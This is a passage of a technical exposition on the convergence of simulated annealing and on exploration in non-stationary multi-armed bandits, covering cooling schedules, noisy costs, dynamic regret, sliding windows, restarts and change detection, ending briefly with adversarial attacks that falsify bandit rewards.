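Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, worked out exactly how slow the cooling has to be. Let *d*\* be the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one. As the temperature falls to zero, the process converges in probability to the set of global minima if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^*}{T(t)}\Big)=\infty .$$

The theorem covers finite sets of options in which the process can reach any option from any other. It also assumes symmetric proposals: the process is as likely to propose *y* from *x* as *x* from *y*.

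The best-known case is *T*(*t*) = *c*/ln(1 + *t*). Substituting it into the sum gives

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^*\ln(1+t)}{c}\Big)=(1+t)^{-d^*/c},$$

and these terms add up to infinity only if the exponent *d*\*/*c* is at most 1. The schedule therefore works if and only if *c* is at least *d*\*, which is 3 for the dial.

With *c* = 1.5, a process that starts at setting 1 leaves it at step *t* with probability ½(1 + *t*)^−4/3^. These probabilities have a finite sum, so some runs never leave setting 1. Multiplying the probabilities of staying at each step gives the share of such runs as 26 per cent.

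Hajek's condition resembles the one for epsilon-greedy, where by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the probabilities of random picks must also add up to infinity. But an epsilon-greedy learner needs only one random pick to try a neglected arm, whereas annealing needs a series of unlikely moves in close succession. With *c* = 2.5, a process in the trap moves from setting 1 to setting 2 infinitely often, but the expected number of complete crossings is finite, and with positive probability the process never gets out. Trying every neighbouring option infinitely often therefore doesn't guarantee escape.

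Convergence in probability means that the chance of being at a global minimum at step *t* tends to one, though the process may still leave that minimum. With *c* = 3, a process at setting 5 moves to setting 4 with probability ½(1 + *t*)^−2/3^. This adds up to about 150 moves in the first million steps, and the total grows without limit after that. The share of all steps that are such moves still tends to zero, as with the random picks of a GLIE learner.

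The threshold also applies when the options form a continuum. *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (Journel and Monmarché, 2021) studies a particle with momentum moving through a continuous landscape. It proves that the process converges under slow logarithmic cooling and fails to under faster cooling, whether logarithmic or not. *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (Tang and Zhou, 2021) shows that, in continuous-time annealing, the probability of being more than a given margin above the minimum falls as a power of time.

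### What the guarantee costs

The temperature falls very slowly because logarithms grow very slowly. With *c* = 3, it reaches 0.3 near step 22,000 and 0.1 near step 10^13^. A computer running a million steps per second would take about four months to reach 0.1. Halving the temperature squares the number of steps, so 0.05 would come near step 10^26^.

The process can also be slow to leave the trap. With *c* = 3 its chance of crossing at step *t* is about 1/(4*t*), so the probability that it is still in the trap falls like *t*^−1/4^. Halving that probability takes 16 times as many steps.

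The dial is an easy problem, because the depth of the trap is only three times the difference in cost between the best two local minima. If a landscape had a trap of depth 30 and cost differences of 1 still mattered, the temperature would reach 0.3 only at step 10^43^. According to Robini, a schedule slow enough for the theorem usually keeps the process too hot throughout any run of practical length, while one that cools in time is liable to end in a poor local minimum.

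Most successful applications therefore use exponential cooling, which multiplies the temperature by a fixed factor at each step. Hajek's sum is then finite, and the process eventually freezes wherever it is. On the dial, a schedule that starts at 5 and multiplies by 0.999 reaches 0.3 after about 2,800 steps, and a process still in the trap at that point has roughly one chance in a thousand of ever leaving.

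*Hypocoercivity in metastable settings and kinetic simulated annealing* (2015) simulated this schedule and five others on a continuous landscape, all starting from temperature 5. Every run eventually froze in some local minimum under the two exponential schedules and the two in which the temperature fell like 1/*t*. After 12,000 steps, the share of runs in the right valley was still changing only under the two logarithmic schedules, where it grew very slowly.

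### The case for cooling faster

Practitioners give up the promise that a run will succeed if it continues forever, but they may not lose much, since every real run ends. Robini thinks too few people know Catoni's 1992 result on the probability that a run of *N* steps ends somewhere other than a global minimum. For any schedule, this probability falls at best roughly like *N*^−1/*D*^, where *D* is the "difficulty" of the landscape. *D* is the largest ratio, among local minima that are not global, of a minimum's depth to its extra cost over the global minimum. Suitable exponential schedules reach this rate.

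A rough calculation for the dial shows where the ratio comes from. An exponential schedule of *N* steps spends about *N*/ln *N* steps near each temperature. Escaping the trap takes a number of steps proportional to exp(3/*T*), so the process can escape until *T* falls to about 3/ln *N*, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that temperature, a process that moves freely is at setting 1 with probability of about exp(−1/*T*), or *N*^−1/3^. The process then freezes, so the failure probability is on the order of 1 per cent for a million steps and 0.1 per cent for a billion.

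Hajek's *d*\* depends only on how deep the traps are, while *D* also depends on how poor the solutions in them are. A deep trap with poor solutions matters less in a finite run, because the process tends to leave it while still hot and is unlikely to return. In one of Robini's example landscapes, *D* is 3, while the corresponding figure for the best fixed temperature is 7. Cutting the failure probability tenfold then takes about a thousand times as many steps with exponential cooling, and about ten million times as many at a fixed temperature.

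However, the cooling rate must suit the length of the run. For a run of *N* steps, Catoni's schedules cool by a fraction of about (ln *N*)/*N* per step, or 0.0014 per cent for a million steps. Someone who wants a better answer at the end of a run has to start again with a slower schedule rather than continue, because the process is already frozen.

Changing the costs can help more than changing the schedule. Applying an increasing function to every cost leaves the best option unchanged. If the function is also concave, so that it flattens out at high costs, it lowers the barriers relative to the differences near the bottom. If the dial's costs are replaced by ln(1 + cost), the trap at setting 1 costs 0.69 and the peak 1.61. The difficulty drops from 3 to 1.3, so a tenfold cut in the failure probability takes about 20 times as many steps instead of a thousand. Robini warns that some functions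 that should in theory give almost unlimited acceleration are unusable in practice. *Landscape modification meets spin systems* (2022) uses a modified landscape to guarantee long-run convergence with cooling of the form *T* = *t*^−*a*^, where *a* is between 0 and 1. With *a* = 1/2, the temperature would reach 0.1 at step 100.

### Noisy measurements

So far the process has used the exact cost of each option. A factory that tests a machine setting for an hour gets only an estimate of its cost, and sometimes a rough estimate takes much less computation than the exact cost. Gelfand and Mitter (1989), in *Simulated Annealing with Noisy or Imprecise Energy Measurements*, add an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero to every comparison between the current option and a neighbour.

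If the errors never shrink, cooling loses its effect. Suppose their standard deviation is always 1. A setting that is 2 worse than the current one then looks better in 2.3 per cent of comparisons. The process moves there each time, however low the temperature, so the noise causes exploration that the designer can't turn off. On the dial, the process would eventually spend about 87 per cent of its steps at setting 5 and 11 per cent back in the trap.

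Gelfand and Mitter prove that when the standard deviation of the noise shrinks faster than the temperature, so that their ratio tends to zero, the noisy process converges in probability to the global minima if and only if the noise-free one does. The ratio matters because the process accepts a worsening of *d* with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), and an error that is small compared with *T* hardly changes this probability. The same condition suffices for non-random errors, such as those of an approximate formula.

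This requirement is mild under logarithmic cooling. Averaging *m* measurements divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*m*, so *m* has to grow only a little faster than (ln *t*)², which is about 100 at step 22,000 and about 900 at step 10^13^. *Convergence Rate of a Simulated Annealing Algorithm with Noisy Observations* (Bouttier and Gavra, 2019) shows how to set the parameters of a modified algorithm to reach a given accuracy and confidence with as few evaluations as possible.

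People who use annealing usually record the best option seen so far, because the process keeps leaving the global minimum. When costs are exact and the process converges, this record is eventually correct with probability one. Noise makes keeping a correct record much harder, because a large early error can make a poor option look better than all the others, and the record may then stay wrong for ever. A greedy learner's estimate can stay wrong in the same way if the learner never returns to an arm after an unlucky first pull.

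To fix this, Gelfand and Mitter start the record late and require the standard deviations to have a finite sum. The probability that the record is right from its first step onwards then tends to one as the starting step gets later. The condition is so strict because the record uses a running total of measured differences, in which errors accumulate. A standard deviation of 1/*t* would still be too large. With *t*^−1.1^ the sum is finite, but if a single measurement has standard deviation 1, each comparison at step 1,000 would need about four million measurements. For the process itself to converge, the number of measurements could grow like (ln *t*)², which is about 50 at that step. Measuring a few promising options afresh at the end would avoid the accumulation.

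### Changing costs

The costs may also change while the process runs. Frigerio and Grillo (1993), in *Simulated annealing with time-dependent energy function*, prove that under suitable conditions the distribution of the process eventually becomes indistinguishable from its moving equilibrium, the distribution it would settle into if the current costs and temperature stayed fixed. Löwe (1996), in *Simulated annealing with time-dependent energy function via Sobolev inequalities*, bounds the difference between these two distributions when cooling is logarithmic and the costs do not change too quickly.

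Robini and Reissman (2011), in *On simulated annealing with temperature-dependent energy and temperature-dependent communication*, report that both papers require that, for some *a* > 0, no cost changes by more than a constant times *n*^−*a*^ at step *n*. The costs need not converge under this condition. With *a* = 3/4, the allowed changes add up to infinity, so the best option could switch infinitely often, as long as the switches become less and less frequent.

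The process must stay warm enough to keep up with changing costs. With *c* = 6, it takes about 4√*t* steps to escape a trap of depth 3, or about 4,000 at step one million. Suppose costs change by at most *t*^−*a*^ per step, and setting 5's cost rises from 0 to 2, making setting 1 the best. With *a* = 3/4, that rise takes at least 63,000 steps at that point, so the process has time to follow. With *a* = 1/4, it could take only 63 steps. By this rough calculation, traps of depth 3 require *c* to be greater than 3/*a* when *a* is at most 1, so faster change requires slower cooling.

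The speed limit no longer applies if the designer controls the changes. Robini and Reissman let the cost function depend on the temperature, so that the process starts on a simplified problem and gains detail as it cools. They prove that this works for finite runs with exponential cooling in stages, with a convergence rate as close as desired to Catoni's optimum. The costs only have to approach the true ones, at any speed, as the temperature falls to zero, provided that the rule for proposing moves meets some weak conditions. In *From simulated annealing to stochastic continuation* (2012), the method drew networks of points and lines better than ordinary annealing did.

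A landscape that changes at a steady pace breaks the condition for every *a*. Suppose settings 1 and 5 swap costs every million steps, which leaves the process in a trap of depth 3 after each swap. With *c* = 3, by step ten million the process has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching the new best setting before the next swap. With *c* = 6, which cools more slowly, the chance does not fall this low until about step 10^14^.

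## What happens when rewards drift, and which repairs work?

When rewards change, a learner whose exploration decays responds more slowly the longer it has been running. Ordinary regret can miss the resulting loss because it compares the learner only with the best single action. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, arm A gives a reward of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, while arm B does the opposite. A learner that always pulls A collects 5,000 and has zero regret, because always pulling B would also have collected 5,000. Switching from A to B halfway would have collected 10,000.

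Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best action in each separate round:

$$\text{Dynamic regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a \mu_t(a)-\mu_t(a_t)\Big),$$

where *μ*~t~(*a*) is the average reward of action *a* in round *t*, and *a*~t~ is the action the learner took. The learner that always pulls A has a dynamic regret of 5,000. If the averages never change, neither does the best action, and dynamic regret equals ordinary pseudo-regret.

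### One change halfway through

A breakpoint is a round at which the reward distributions change. One breakpoint is enough to defeat epsilon-greedy with a constant ε. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove this in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, using two arms with deterministic rewards. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. The learner pulls each arm once, then follows epsilon-greedy, estimating each arm's value by the average of all its rewards so far. Over *T* rounds it loses at least *T*/8 on average, whatever the value of ε.

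The proof counts pulls of arm 2. Suppose the learner has pulled it *B* times before the breakpoint and received 0 each time. After *y* further pulls that each return 1, the average is *y*/(*B* + *y*), which reaches 1/2 only when *y* equals *B*. Until then, every greedy pick goes to arm 1, so only random picks can raise arm 2's average. The learner therefore needs *B* random picks of arm 2 after the breakpoint before it can choose that arm greedily.

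The two halves are equally long and ε is constant, so the number of random picks of arm 2 has the same distribution in each half. With probability at least 1/2, the second half contains no more of these picks than the first. In that case, the learner has not recovered by the end of the run, because it must also outweigh the zero from its initial pull. It then loses 1/2 on every greedy pick in the second half. If ε is small, the total loss is about *T*/4 with probability at least 1/2, so the average loss is at least about *T*/8.

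Raising ε doesn't help. The learner gathers new evidence faster after the break, but it has also recorded more zeros before the break, which the new evidence must outweigh. Random picks also lose reward, since half of them land on the worse arm. With two arms, the bound is roughly (1 + ε)*T*/8, so it is lowest when the learner hardly explores.

Mendelson and Tadmor call this delay "belief inertia". Old observations outweigh new ones, so the learner is slow to revise its ranking of the arms. The loss is proportional to *T* because the breakpoint comes later in a longer run. If the break came at round 1,000 of a much longer run, a learner with ε = 0.1 would recover near round 2,000 and afterwards lose reward only through its random picks.

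UCB1, the rule that adds a bonus to rarely pulled arms, can do even worse. In one example with a million rounds, both arms give a reward of 0 for the first 30,000 rounds, and the learner pulls each arm 15,000 times. Then arm 1 starts to give a reward of 1 and arm 2 a reward of 0.043. The next pull goes to arm 2 with probability 1/2. If it does, the small reward lifts the sum of arm 2's average and bonus just above arm 1's. From then on, the rise in arm 2's average always makes up for the fall in its bonus, so the learner pulls arm 2 until the end of the run and never observes arm 1's higher reward. On average over both cases, the loss is about 464,000. In general, Mendelson and Tadmor prove that UCB1 can lose more than 0.3(1 − 1/*K*)*T* over *T* rounds with *K* arms once *T* exceeds 32*K* ln *T*, whether or not the learner knows *T* in advance.

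### The same change when exploration fades

Their theorem for epsilon-greedy covers only a constant ε. Expected counts, which are not in their paper, give an idea of what happens with ε = *c*/*t*. Let the break come at round τ. By then, the learner has pulled arm 2 about 1 + (*c*/*K*) ln τ times, including the initial pull. Between the break and some later round *n*, it makes about (*c*/*K*) ln(*n*/τ) random picks of arm 2. The two counts are equal when

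$$n=\tau^2\,e^{K/c}.$$

With *K* = 2 and *c* = 1, a learner whose rewards change at round 1,000 recovers near round 7 million and loses about 3.5 million in reward before then. These figures are rough because they depend on only four or five random picks after the change, so luck can easily shift them by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

The table applies the same calculation to other learners. The schedule 111/*t* comes from Auer and colleagues' rule for a gap of 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, each new reward moves the arm's estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward.

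| Exploration and estimate | Rounds to recover, break at 1,000 | Rounds to recover, break at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1/*t*, average of all rewards | 7 million | 7 × 10^12^ |
| ε = 111/*t* (at most 1), average of all rewards | 23,000 | 2 × 10^10^ |
| ε = 0.1, average of all rewards | 1,000 | 1 million |
| ε = 1/*t*, step size 0.1 | 1.2 billion | 10^12^ |
| ε = 0.1, step size 0.1 | 140 | 140 |

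In the last row, the estimate for arm 2 starts at 0 and passes 1/2 after seven pulls that pay 1, since it is then 1 − 0.9^7^, or about 0.52. Random picks land on arm 2 once in 20 rounds on average, so seven of them take about 140 rounds, however long the learner has been running. The fourth row has the same step size but takes over a billion rounds, because the learner so rarely pulls arm 2. If a repair changes only how the learner updates its estimates, or only how much it explores, the delay still grows the longer the learner has been running.

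After the last abrupt change in rewards, they are fixed again, and the learner with ε = 1/*t* converges, as the GLIE theorem guarantees. But if the arms it rarely tries keep improving, its estimates may never catch up with their rewards.

A drop in the favourite arm's reward is easier to detect, since the learner pulls that arm nearly every round. If the favourite gave a reward of 1 for 1,000 rounds and then dropped to 0, while another arm gave 1/2, a learner that averages all past rewards would switch after about 1,000 more rounds, and a learner with step size 0.1 would switch after seven.

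The fast learner in the last row gives up some reward for its speed, even when nothing changes. On arms like these, its random picks lose 0.025 per round, or 25,000 in a million rounds. With noisy rewards, its estimates also keep fluctuating, so it often ranks two similar arms wrongly.

### What no learner can avoid

A designer could reduce these losses by exploring less, or with smaller steps, in an environment that changes little. Calculating the possible reduction requires a measure of change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*, take the largest change in any arm's average reward between consecutive rounds and sum these changes over the run. The variation budget *V* is an upper limit on this total. In the example where one arm's average reward stays at 1/2 and the other's jumps from 0 to 1, the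 total is 1.

They prove that for every learner there is some sequence of rewards within the budget on which its dynamic regret is at least a constant times

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

They assume that the learner's actions don't affect the average rewards and that the rewards it observes haven't been falsified.

A run of a million rounds with a drift budget of 1 can be split into 100 batches of 10,000 rounds. In each batch, one arm chosen at random has an average reward of 0.51 and the other has 0.50, which uses at most 0.01 of the budget. Ignoring constant factors, the learner needs 1/0.01² = 10,000 observations to tell apart two noisy arms whose averages differ by 0.01, so the batch is over by the time it has found the better arm. It loses on the order of 100 per batch and 10,000 in total, which is *T*^2/3^. With fixed rewards, the worst-case loss is only on the order of √*T*, or 1,000.

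The learner would detect larger changes sooner, and the budget would allow fewer of them. With smaller changes, each mistake would add less regret. The batches of 10,000 rounds do the most damage because they balance these effects. Many small changes are therefore worse than a single large one. When the number of breakpoints is fixed, some learners have worst-case dynamic regret that grows only like √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, even if each break is as large as possible.

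If the total change is proportional to the length of the run, say 0.001 per round, the worst batches last 100 rounds and have a gap of 0.1, however long the run is. The learner loses some fraction of 0.1 in every round, so its dynamic regret is proportional to *T*. No rule for exploring or forgetting can prevent this, because the information goes out of date as fast as the learner can collect it. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) conclude in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that under gradual change, average dynamic regret can tend to zero only if the change per round also tends to zero. With sudden breaks, the intervals between them must grow with the length of the run for average dynamic regret to tend to zero.

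The best exploration rate, again ignoring constants, is (*V*/*T*)^1/3^. This is about 0.01 for a million rounds with a budget of 1, and 0.1 under steady drift of 0.001 per round. Under steady drift the rate does not depend on *T*, so a designer who expects such drift should keep exploration constant.

### Discounts and windows

The simplest way to keep a learner responsive is to limit how much old rewards count. A constant step size does this for the arm the learner pulls, but the estimate of a neglected arm stays at its last value. Garivier and Moulines (2011) introduced two versions of UCB that also reduce or remove the influence of old evidence on neglected arms. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of all past evidence by a factor such as 0.99 after every round. Sliding-window UCB calculates averages and exploration bonuses from only the last *w* rounds. As an arm's observations drop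 out of the window, its exploration bonus rises until the learner pulls it again.

A short window throws away useful information and a long one retains misleading information. Mendelson and Tadmor show that this dilemma has no good solution for the standard form of sliding-window UCB. For every window length, there is an instance with at most one breakpoint on which its dynamic regret is at least

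$$\frac{1}{20}\min\big\{T,\ (K\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\big\}.$$

The instance for short windows has no breakpoint. Suppose the window is 10,000 rounds long, arm 1 always pays 0.064 and arm 2 always pays 0. The bonuses are so large compared with the gap that the learner pulls arm 1 only when pulls of arm 2 make up at least 15 per cent of the window. Each pull of arm 2 drops out of the window after 10,000 rounds, so the learner has to keep pulling it. After the first 10,000 rounds, at least 13 per cent of the learner's pulls go to arm 2, even though the rewards contain no noise. Over a million rounds, it earns at least 8,300 less than it would by always pulling arm 1.

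A longer window reduces the loss from repeated exploration, but it makes the learner vulnerable to an instance like the one that trapped UCB1. After a break, the learner can lock onto the wrong arm and stay there until the old observations leave the window. With a window of *w* rounds, the exploration loss falls roughly like *T*/√*w*, and the loss from staying on the wrong arm grows like *w*. Balancing them gives a window of about *T*^2/3^ rounds and a loss of the same order.

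Other methods do better on very long runs when there is at most one breakpoint. Exp3.S, which the next subsection describes, has a regret guarantee on the order of √(*KT* ln(*KT*)) in that case. With two arms and a million rounds, the lower bound on regret for sliding-window UCB is only about 1,500. Even if the constant in the Exp3.S guarantee were 1, the lower bound would not exceed that guarantee until about three billion rounds. The theorem is a reason in principle to look for other methods, but it doesn't much help in choosing one for a run of ordinary length.

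Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, report the same limitation more broadly, for fixed windows, fixed discounts and restarts at fixed intervals. Earlier guarantees for these methods reached *L*^1/3^*T*^2/3^ at best, even if the designer knew *L*, the number of stretches between breaks. The best possible rate is √(*LT*).

### Exponential weights and restarts

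Exp3 is a learning rule for rewards that need not follow a fixed distribution. Its one parameter, γ, sets how often it picks at random.

1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
2. With probability γ, pick an arm uniformly at random. Otherwise, pick one with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Divide the reward by the total probability with which this arm was due to be picked, and count 0 for every other arm.
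4. Multiply the weight of the chosen arm by exp(γ × corrected reward/*K*), and return to step 2.

The division in step 3 is called importance weighting. Suppose an arm's reward is 1 and the learner picks that arm with probability 0.05. On average, the corrected reward is 20 in one round out of 20 and 0 in the other 19, so it averages 1, the arm's actual reward. The corrected rewards therefore give an unbiased estimate of every arm's reward in every round, including rounds in which the learner pulled a different arm. The estimates are noisy, though, because a reward of 1 shows up as an occasional 20 among many zeros.

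An arm's weight is the exponential of γ/*K* times its estimated total reward, so apart from its random picks, Exp3 is softmax applied to totals. Totals are also slow to reflect a change. If the two arms of the earlier example change at round 500,000, arm 1 has an estimated total of about 250,000 by then and arm 2 has 0. Arm 2 then gains 1/2 per round on arm 1, so it takes another 500,000 rounds to catch up. This delay is consistent with Exp3's guarantee, which covers only ordinary regret.

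Besbes and colleagues repair this with Rexp3, which restarts Exp3 at fixed intervals and resets all weights to 1. The best interval is about (*K* ln *K*)^1/3^(*T*/*V*)^2/3^ rounds. For two arms, a million rounds and a budget of 1, the learner restarts about every 11,000 rounds. It picks at random in just under 1 per cent of rounds, or about 8,500 times in all, compared with about 14 times under ε = 1/*t*. The dynamic regret of Rexp3 matches their lower bound apart from constants and a small factor that depends on the number of arms, so no learner can have a much better worst-case guarantee within a given budget. But at each restart Rexp3 discards everything it has learned, even if the rewards have not changed.

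Exp3.S, due to Auer and colleagues, reduces the influence of old rewards more gradually. After every round, it also gives each arm a small, equal share of the total weight, so no arm can fall too far behind to recover. With the settings that Besbes and colleagues recommend for a million rounds and a budget of 1, arm 2 catches up after roughly 1,000 rounds on average, even if the break comes at round 500,000. With those settings, Exp3.S comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate.

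They simulated it on two arms whose average rewards rise and fall in opposite directions along a sine curve, in runs of up to 300 million rounds. With a fixed budget of 3, the regret grew like *T*^0.68^, close to the predicted *T*^2/3^. When the budget grew like √*T*, the exponent was 0.81, compared with a predicted 0.83. Exp3.S with its original settings, which suit a small number of breaks, had an exponent of 1 there, so its average loss per round did not fall.

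The settings depend on *V*, which the designer rarely knows. If the designer assumes *V* but the actual variation is *v*, the guarantee for Rexp3 is proportional to

$$T^{2/3}\max\big\{V^{1/3},\ v/V^{2/3}\big\}.$$

If the designer assumes the amount of change is 1 and it is actually 8, the bound is four times as high as it would be with the correct settings. If the designer assumes 8 and it is actually 1, the bound is only twice as high. So overestimating the amount of change raises the bound less than underestimating it by the same factor. Besbes and colleagues also tried running several copies of Exp3.S, each set for a different budget, under a master rule that learns which copy to follow. This adapted well in their simulations, but they have no proof that it does so in general.

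### Detecting the change

Restarting on a fixed schedule discards useful data when rewards haven't changed. A learner can instead test for a change and restart, or explore more, only when the test detects one. A typical test compares an arm's recent rewards with its earlier ones and signals a change when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Setting a higher threshold for that difference reduces needless restarts but delays the response to real changes.

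A learner that tests for changes still has to keep sampling arms that look bad. In the example where arm 1's reward stays at 1/2 and arm 2's rises from 0 to 1, a learner that pulls only arm 1 collects no evidence of the change, so no test can detect it. Testing can only reduce the number of pulls the learner needs before it acts on a change.

*Epsilon Decay (Nonstationary Exploration)* (2023) describes an experimental feature of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine-learning program, that implements this approach. The exploration rate is one divided by the cube root of the number of examples a model has processed, so it is 0.1 after 1,000 examples and 0.01 after a million. The program runs a champion model, which makes the decisions, alongside challengers that have processed fewer examples. Each challenger has a limit on how many examples it may have processed. With five models and a champion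 that has processed 1,000 examples, the limits are about 3, 16, 63 and 251. When a challenger exceeds its limit, the program removes it, moves each model below it up one position, and starts a new model at the bottom.

The program keeps a confidence interval for each model's performance. If a challenger's lower limit exceeds the champion's upper limit over the same examples, the challenger replaces the champion. The new champion has a shorter history, so its old observations carry less weight and its exploration rate is higher. If a model with 55 examples replaces one with 1,000, the rate rises from 0.10 to 0.26, then declines again.

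The cube root is a cautious choice. A champion that is never replaced makes about 15,000 random picks in its first million examples, which is on the order of *T*^2/3^ and similar to the theoretical recommendation for a constant budget. But the old champion chooses the actions until a challenger replaces it, so evidence about a neglected option arrives at the champion's low exploration rate. With two options, that rate after a million examples is one random observation of the neglected option in every 200 examples.

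The evidence for detection is favourable but comes from simple problems. In simulated bandits with occasional abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that methods with formal change tests consistently did better than random-restart methods, including one that used prior knowledge of how much the environment would change. These bandits suit detection because the rewards stay constant between changes, whereas slow, continuous drift has no single moment of change to detect.

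### When nobody knows how much will change

For bandits, specialised methods published in 2019 achieved near-optimal dynamic regret without requiring the number or size of the changes as input. Wei and Luo extended this to a wide range of problems with MASTER, a procedure that adapts a learning rule designed for fixed rewards to changing ones. When the rewards hardly change, the original rule must produce an optimistic estimate of the best available reward and earn rewards that on average come close to that estimate. UCB1 and many of its relatives meet both conditions.

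MASTER runs copies of the base rule for different lengths of time. Within a block of 1,024 rounds, one copy runs for the whole block, and shorter copies, with lengths of 512, 256 and so on down to 1, start at random times. For example, the block has 64 slots for copies of length 16, and for a typical base rule each slot has a one-in-eight chance of being used. When copies overlap, the shortest makes the decision and learns from the result while the others pause.

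A short copy starts without old observations, so it can quickly find a large improvement in a neglected arm. Longer copies have time to find smaller changes, which take more data to detect but reduce reward less per round if missed. In the example where arm 1's reward stays at 1/2 and arm 2's rises from 0 to 1, a fresh copy that starts after the change tries both arms and soon prefers arm 2.

MASTER restarts from scratch if either of two tests is positive. The first checks whether a finished copy has earned much more than the optimistic estimates allowed for, which suggests that some arm has improved. The second checks whether rewards since the start of the block have fallen well short of those estimates, which suggests that a favoured arm has become worse.

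Apart from logarithmic factors, the dynamic regret in most settings is then at most on the order of

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{LT},\ V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T}\big\}.$$

This is the best possible rate, even for a designer who knows *L* and *V*. In Markov decision processes that are not divided into episodes, MASTER reaches this rate only with extra information, such as an upper bound on the time it takes to get from one state to another.

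The constants omitted from this rate are very large. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that the first test cannot be positive in a run of a million rounds, because its threshold is at least 15 and the quantity it measures can never exceed 1, since all rewards lie between 0 and 1. They prove that the two tests can both work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion rounds, though by the same inequalities the second test alone could be positive from about 80 million. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for two-armed bandits, the minimum for both rises to 143 billion.

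In shorter runs, MASTER therefore behaves much like a method that restarts at random. Its guarantee is also uninformative up to about 4 × 10^14^ rounds, because the upper bound on its regret is higher than *T*, the most regret any learner can have when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The simulations agreed with this analysis, and methods with dedicated change tests beat MASTER on the simple bandits. The criticism concerns the constants, and the theorem still holds. A learner can adapt to an unknown amount of drift at the best rate, but MASTER does not yet do so over any realistic number of rounds.

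### Letting old values decay

In a problem with many states, a learner may not return to a state for a long time, and its estimates there go out of date without any new reward to correct them. Researchers who model the behaviour of rodents have used a version of Q-learning that deals with this for simple choices. After each choice, the values of all the actions not taken move a little towards a baseline *b*:

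$$Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(a)+\eta\,b .$$

The effect depends on the baseline. In the two-armed example, if *b* = 1 and η = 0.01, the estimate for the neglected arm 2 rises from 0 to above 1/2 in 69 rounds, and even a purely greedy learner then tries the arm again. With *b* = 0, the estimate would stay at 0 and the learner would never try arm 2 again.

*Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to learners that store their values in a neural network. During training, the method repeatedly samples states at random from all possible states, visited or not, and moves their values towards the baseline *b*. Regular visits keep a state's values up to date, while a neglected state's values gradually approach *b*. The method needs no restarts and no test for change.

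Their analysis shows when forgetting is worthwhile. An old estimate may be wrong because it was initially inaccurate and because the true value has since drifted. If the bound on these two errors together is larger than the distance between the baseline and the true value, forgetting at once gives the lowest overall error bound. If it is smaller, not forgetting at all does. A learner usually can't tell which case it is in, so designers choose a forgetting rate in between.

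They tested the method on six simulated tasks that change during training. In CartPole, the learner balances a pole on a cart while the force it can apply weakens. In MountainCar, it drives a car up a hill while the engine loses power. The correct landing pad switches from time to time in the lunar lander tasks, as does the rewarded box in ChooseBox. The base learner was a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) on four tasks and a related method called soft actor-critic on the other two. One comparison was PPO, a widely used on-policy method. The table gives the average reward over all of training, averaged over ten runs.

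| Task | Base learner | Base learner with value decay | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 98.9 | 394.3 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar | −187.3 | −177.3 | −147.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 945.0 | 984.1 | 860.1 |
| Lunar lander, discrete actions | −280.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| Lunar lander, continuous actions | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Value decay improved the base learner on every task. It had the best average rank of the six methods compared, 2.0 against 2.3 for PPO, but the difference was not statistically significant. Störck and colleagues attribute PPO's good results to its learning only from recent experience. The other learners store past experience and keep training on it after it is out of date.

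They suggest that the deep Q-network failed to adapt because its exploration schedule wasn't designed for drift. In CartPole, for example, ε falls to 0.05 over the first 16 per cent of training and stays there. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version with value decay used the same schedule and earned four times as much. On MountainCar, the plain network also greatly overestimated values. Each step gives a reward of −1, so no state can have a positive value, yet even a variant designed to curb overestimation produced values of around 6,000. Value decay kept values to a few tens.

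This makes it hard to say how much of the gain comes from forgetting outdated information. When Störck and colleagues ran the same tasks without drift, value decay still improved results on all of them except ChooseBox, where it made no difference. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from stabilising the network, which would also help in a fixed environment.

On MountainCar, the baseline of 0 was higher than any true value, so states the learner had not visited for a while looked attractive. As the engine weakened and the usual route stopped working, the learner tried neighbouring routes. The baseline encouraged exploration, as a random exploration rate would, but it directed the learner to the states where its information was oldest. The method requires the designer to choose a suitable baseline and decay rate for each task and to generate plausible states at random, which is difficult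 when the states are images.

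## Can an outsider steer the learner through its rewards?

The drift in the last section happened regardless of what the learner did, but some rewards come from people who would gain if the learner chose differently. A rival can send bots that search for a product and ignore its advertisement, so that the platform's learner underestimates how often people click on it. A seller can plan its prices around how a buyer learns from them. The two cases need different defences, because the bots corrupt the learner's data while the seller's prices are real.

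### Falsified rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who intercepts the learner's rewards. In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the reward it produced, and can change that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker tries to make the learner pull one inferior arm, the target, nearly all the time while changing the rewards as little as possible in total.

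Against an epsilon-greedy learner, the attacker lowers the reward only when the learner pulls an arm other than the target, and just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's, with a safety margin for noise. Every greedy pick then goes to the target, so the attacker has to act only when a random pick lands on another arm.

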